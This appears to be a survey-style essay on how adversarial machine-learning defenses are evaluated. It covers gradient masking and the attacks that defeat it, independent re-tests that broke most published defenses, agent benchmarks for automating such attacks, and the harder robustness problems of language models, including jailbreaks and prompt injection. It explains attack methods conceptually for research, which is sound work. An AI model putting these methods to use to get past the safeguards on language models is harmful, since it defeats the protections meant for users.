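Researchers agreed on scores before they agreed on terms. NIST published its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that make predictions, it separates evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It counts attacks that use adversarial examples as evasion, which combines the deep-learning researchers' term with the security researchers' older one.

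The 2025 edition of the taxonomy has a separate part on generative AI, which covers both direct attacks through a user's prompts and indirect prompt injection. RobustBench covers a small part of the taxonomy, evasion attacks on image classifiers by an attacker who knows the whole model. The taxonomy defines the newer attacks but doesn't include a standard test for them, so two teams can both report resistance to indirect prompt injection after trying attacks of very different strength. CleverHans's developers described the same problem for images in 2016.

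## Independent tests of published defenses, and disputes over relevance

Before 2020, researchers had neither AutoAttack nor RobustBench, and RobustBench excludes defenses that AutoAttack cannot test fairly. Independent researchers therefore had to test most published defenses by designing a new attack for each one. The three main studies of this kind, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, covered 32 defenses, and only two were as robust as their developers had reported.

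### How gradient masking misleads a tester

A model masks its gradient when the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a classifier without masking labels a picture "light" when the score 10(x − 0.55) is above zero, where x is the value of a single pixel. A picture with x = 0.57 scores 0.2, so its label is "light". The gradient is 10, so lowering x lowers the score. An attacker who may change x by 0.03 can lower it to 0.54, where the score is −0.1 and the label is "dark".

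Now the defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before scoring it, so 0.57 becomes 0.6, which scores 0.5. Moving x from 0.57 to 0.569 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves x where it is. A tester who runs this attack records the picture as robust. But 0.54 rounds to 0.5, which scores −0.5, so the alteration that fooled the original model also fools the defended one.

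An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the model as usual but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. The gradient is then 10 again, and the attack finds 0.54. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this trick as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They also addressed two other kinds of masking. If a defense adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defense passes the picture through a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the chain.

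A fixed attack written before a defense existed is not adapted to that defense, so a defender who tests only against such an attack will report a high accuracy in good faith.

### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 several groups had turned from classifying altered pictures correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors described in the first seven papers on the idea. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but doesn't have the finished detector.

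Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Some of the original tests had used only weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the detectors gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the digits that a strong attack had altered to fool the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of their changes to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector measured how typical a picture looked for its class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered pictures scored as more typical than the originals.

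The most successful detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered pictures. They traced the failure to their loss function and replaced it with a sum of losses over several randomly thinned networks, after which the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced the attack to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them. A defender who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust to an adaptive test.

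In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked several combinations of detectors and found them not much harder to fool than the individual detectors.

### The defenses at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted by ICLR in 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine had been proposed as a way to analyze adversarial examples rather than as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

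One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers wanted to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

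The original paper's results already contained a warning sign. Pictures altered to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, but the attack with full access to the defended model lowered it only to 80%, although extra knowledge should never make an attacker less successful. Athalye and colleagues listed other symptoms of masking: a one-step attack may succeed more often than a many-step one, random search may find failures that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack may stay below 100% success even when the attacker can change the picture without limit.

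Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random versions as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Only two defenses held up, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant with much lower claimed accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had already run the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

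### Guidelines and thirteen more failures

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that covered topics from the reasons for studying defenses to the settings of individual attacks. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported the results for all of them. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defense.

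The table gives examples from the 2018 and 2020 studies. In each case the attacker could change a pixel by about 8/255.

| Defense | Re-tested | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture toward more typical ones | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
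| Mixup Inference, which blends a picture with others | 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training, which deletes and rebuilds pixels | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with one detector per class | 2020 | 30% | 11% |

Mixup Inference added almost nothing to the score of its underlying network, which was already 42.5%. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which reached over 40% on the same kind of network. ME-Net's developers had trained the model against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

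Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right, and expected the defense to survive. But the developers' own attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. An attacker needs to fool only one, so the attack wasted much of the permitted change to the input. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy to 11%.

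Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team whose defense they attacked. All but one agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. None of the attacks needed a new technique, so the original tests failed because their methods were poor.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gave three reasons why published defenses kept failing. First, good evaluations are hard to do. Second, recent major conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers on defenses, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them. Third, researchers who spend six months building a defense have little reason to break it, because a negative result is hard to publish. Carlini saw better habits but couldn't say whether the defenses themselves were improving.

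### Whether published claims became more reliable

| Study | Defenses originally tested with adaptive attacks | Code available | Claims that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Almost none | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2018 | About a third | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 2020 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13, some on request | 0 of 13 |

The middle columns show that in three years, adaptive testing and shared code went from rare to normal in the papers the re-testers examined. This made it much easier for outsiders to check a claim.

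The last column can't show a trend because the samples differ too much. Carlini and Wagner studied only detectors, Athalye and colleagues tested every defense of a certain kind from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses based on a variety of ideas. Unusual defenses probably fail more often than versions of adversarial training, which testers already know how to attack. In Croce and Hein's broader sample, most models scored no more than ten points below their published robust accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2020, published figures were therefore fairly reliable for familiar methods but unreliable for new ones.

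The 2020 study is also a weak test of the guidelines. Eight of the thirteen defenses it tested date from 2018 or 2019, so their developers had little or no time to use the guidelines. All five from 2020 failed as well, which suggests that published advice alone wasn't enough, but five papers are too few to be sure.

More recent evidence is mixed and comes from narrower topics. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past many patch defenses, but at least one stayed robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model, reports that changing both the loss function and the learning rate exposed a weakness in a 2024 defense. The defense's developers had tried each change separately but not both together.

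Some new defenses are better tested but still rely on an old design. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense against attackers who can only query a model, tests it with two adaptive attacks, and reports the more damaging result. The defense misdirects the attacker's estimate of the gradient. That may be reasonable if the attacker never obtains the model, but it resembles the gradient masking that failed in 2018.

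Nobody knows what share of published defenses would survive a good test. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Its developers spent a few hours trying to run the code of each of 211 defenses and succeeded with only 46. The failures were mostly due to outdated software and missing instructions. Academics rarely consider breaking a single defense publishable, so researchers tend to publish such attacks in batches. Many defenses have probably never faced an independent attack, and the tested ones aren't a random sample.

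The testing also depended on very few people. Carlini co-wrote all three main studies, as well as the guidelines and *AutoAdvExBench*. Wagner worked on the first two studies, and Mądry, whose own defense had survived testing in 2018, worked on the third. The testing did correct errors, but volunteers ran it, and conferences didn't require defenses to pass such a test before publication.

### Automating the attacks

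Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need adjustment to the particular defense. *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at ICML in 2025, tests whether language models can design such attacks. Each model gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a set bound. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

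The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from Google's self-study course on evaluating defenses. The best agent on the real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses but only 6 of the real ones.

The agents followed the steps a person would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a standard form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The agents never found a fix when a defense masked its gradients. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. The agents failed on all 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming framework, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have.

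Those results are for models from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents built on leading language models discovered attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods at getting language models to ignore their safety rules or obey planted instructions. These algorithms require access to the model's weights. The task suits an agent because every attempt produces a score to improve. Developing an attack for a particular defense is harder, but the claim that nobody can automate it looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

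Automation could ease the shortage of expert testers. A conference could run a capable agent against every submitted defense, though a defense that withstood the agent could still fail against a later attack.

### Harder problems with language models

Language models are now used to attack defenses, and they are also the newest systems that need defending. Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones with images. They gave the ICML 2026 version of their paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

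"Harmful" output from a language model has no formal definition. Almost any text might produce it, so a tester cannot limit the input with a natural bound like the ε used for images. Some researchers also assume an attacker who can retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

Finding the worst input is also harder for text than for images. Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can't change a word slightly along a gradient. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still found stronger attacks than automated search did, unlike with images. Defenders therefore can't simply generate the strongest attacks and train against them, as they do in adversarial training.

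The scoring is also uncertain. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that model makes mistakes, and attackers can cause them deliberately. A defense that filters answers with a similar model will score well partly because both models miss the same harmful answers. Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request would be safe but useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

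Rando and colleagues partly accept the objection that these difficulties come from finally studying real threats instead of a simplified one. They say papers on real vulnerabilities can be valuable even when the problem is vague, but papers meant to advance understanding should use small, precise problems like those the ℓ∞ rule once provided. They also acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved.

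Their argument that measurement has become harder is persuasive. The new title goes further than the evidence, because researchers who can't measure progress reliably can't show that there has been none.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the common practice of testing defenses for language models by replaying a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. Carlini and Wagner criticized the same error in 2017, and the paper judges current practice worse than testing on images was a decade earlier. The lesson evidently didn't carry over automatically from images to language models, even though some of the same people worked on both.

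### Whether real attackers use these methods

Critics had meanwhile questioned whether robustness to tiny pixel changes mattered outside the laboratory. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who studies a particular set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing real-world example where those rules apply. Goodfellow, a founder of the field, was a co-author.

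Companies didn't seem worried about attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported interviews with staff at 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that answered whether they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 did not. Only six organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said it "looks futuristic". When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organizations chose corrupted training data and two chose adversarial examples.

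The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, warned that the sample left out start-ups and consisted mostly of organizations in security-sensitive fields in the United States and Europe. Interviews about what people fear are also poor evidence of what attackers can do. Several respondents assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks by examining a commercial system that detects phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) from their appearance. In July 2022 the system flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods, such as blurring, cropping or stretching a logo, restyling the company's name, or leaving the name out, and nothing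 suggested that they had used gradients.

The study can't rule out gradient attacks because, as Apruzzese and colleagues note, only the attacker knows for certain how a page was made. The sample also contains only pages that the system classified with low confidence. A very successful adversarial example would have produced a wrong answer with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Still, the simple tricks worked often enough that criminals had little reason to try anything harder.

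Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook fights spam. An attacker has to get past checks on automation, account access and behavior before a model judges the content, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which check failed. Academic tests rarely reproduce these conditions. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% included experiments on real systems.

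*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) bases its argument on a review of supposedly real cases. In many of them, academics had carried out the attack without malice, or the defender could have reduced the risk by ordinary means such as restricting and auditing a model's predictions. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise found that the threats academics study often don't match how organizations use AI.

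The objection that adversarial attacks have little practical relevance is still strongest for systems that outsiders can't inspect or query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises it for network-intrusion detectors, where protecting against an attack that nobody has recorded would be a heavy burden on developers.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of worst-case testing answer that gradients help a tester find existing failures quickly, and that an attacker may reach the same failures by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes instead of gradient-guided ones and keeps whichever works best. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can rule out a more capable attacker in the future.

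Carlini and colleagues give a reason to study robustness that doesn't depend on attackers. A model can beat people on ordinary pictures and still do worse than the least informed person on slightly altered ones, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. On this view, robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses. The argument justifies research on tiny changes as science, but it doesn't show that a company should pay for adversarial training. Papers that use a security threat to motivate a scientific question are therefore open to the critics' complaint.

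The strongest reply is that the testing methods proved useful elsewhere. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on language models that look up documents before answering, tests against attackers who know the defense and adapt to it. It cites the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 as the source of this method. The October 2026 defense against query attacks uses the averaging technique that Athalye and colleagues applied to randomized models. Attackers now also have clearer motives to target AI systems, since an agent that reads email or web pages can leak data or take harmful actions.

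The defenses have transferred less well than the tests to models that combine images and language. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that adversarial training still works on these models but scales poorly to larger ones. The proven guarantees of randomized smoothing usually do not extend to all changes too small for a person to notice. The paper concludes that no existing defense is satisfactory for such models already in use.

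Some of the field's leading testers have moved toward the critics' position. In the slides *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, such as malware detectors and ad blockers, and to choose realistic threat models. The critics also published within the field. At the first SaTML conference, Apruzzese and colleagues, including practitioners from Meta and Norton, argued that academic researchers were working on the wrong attacks.
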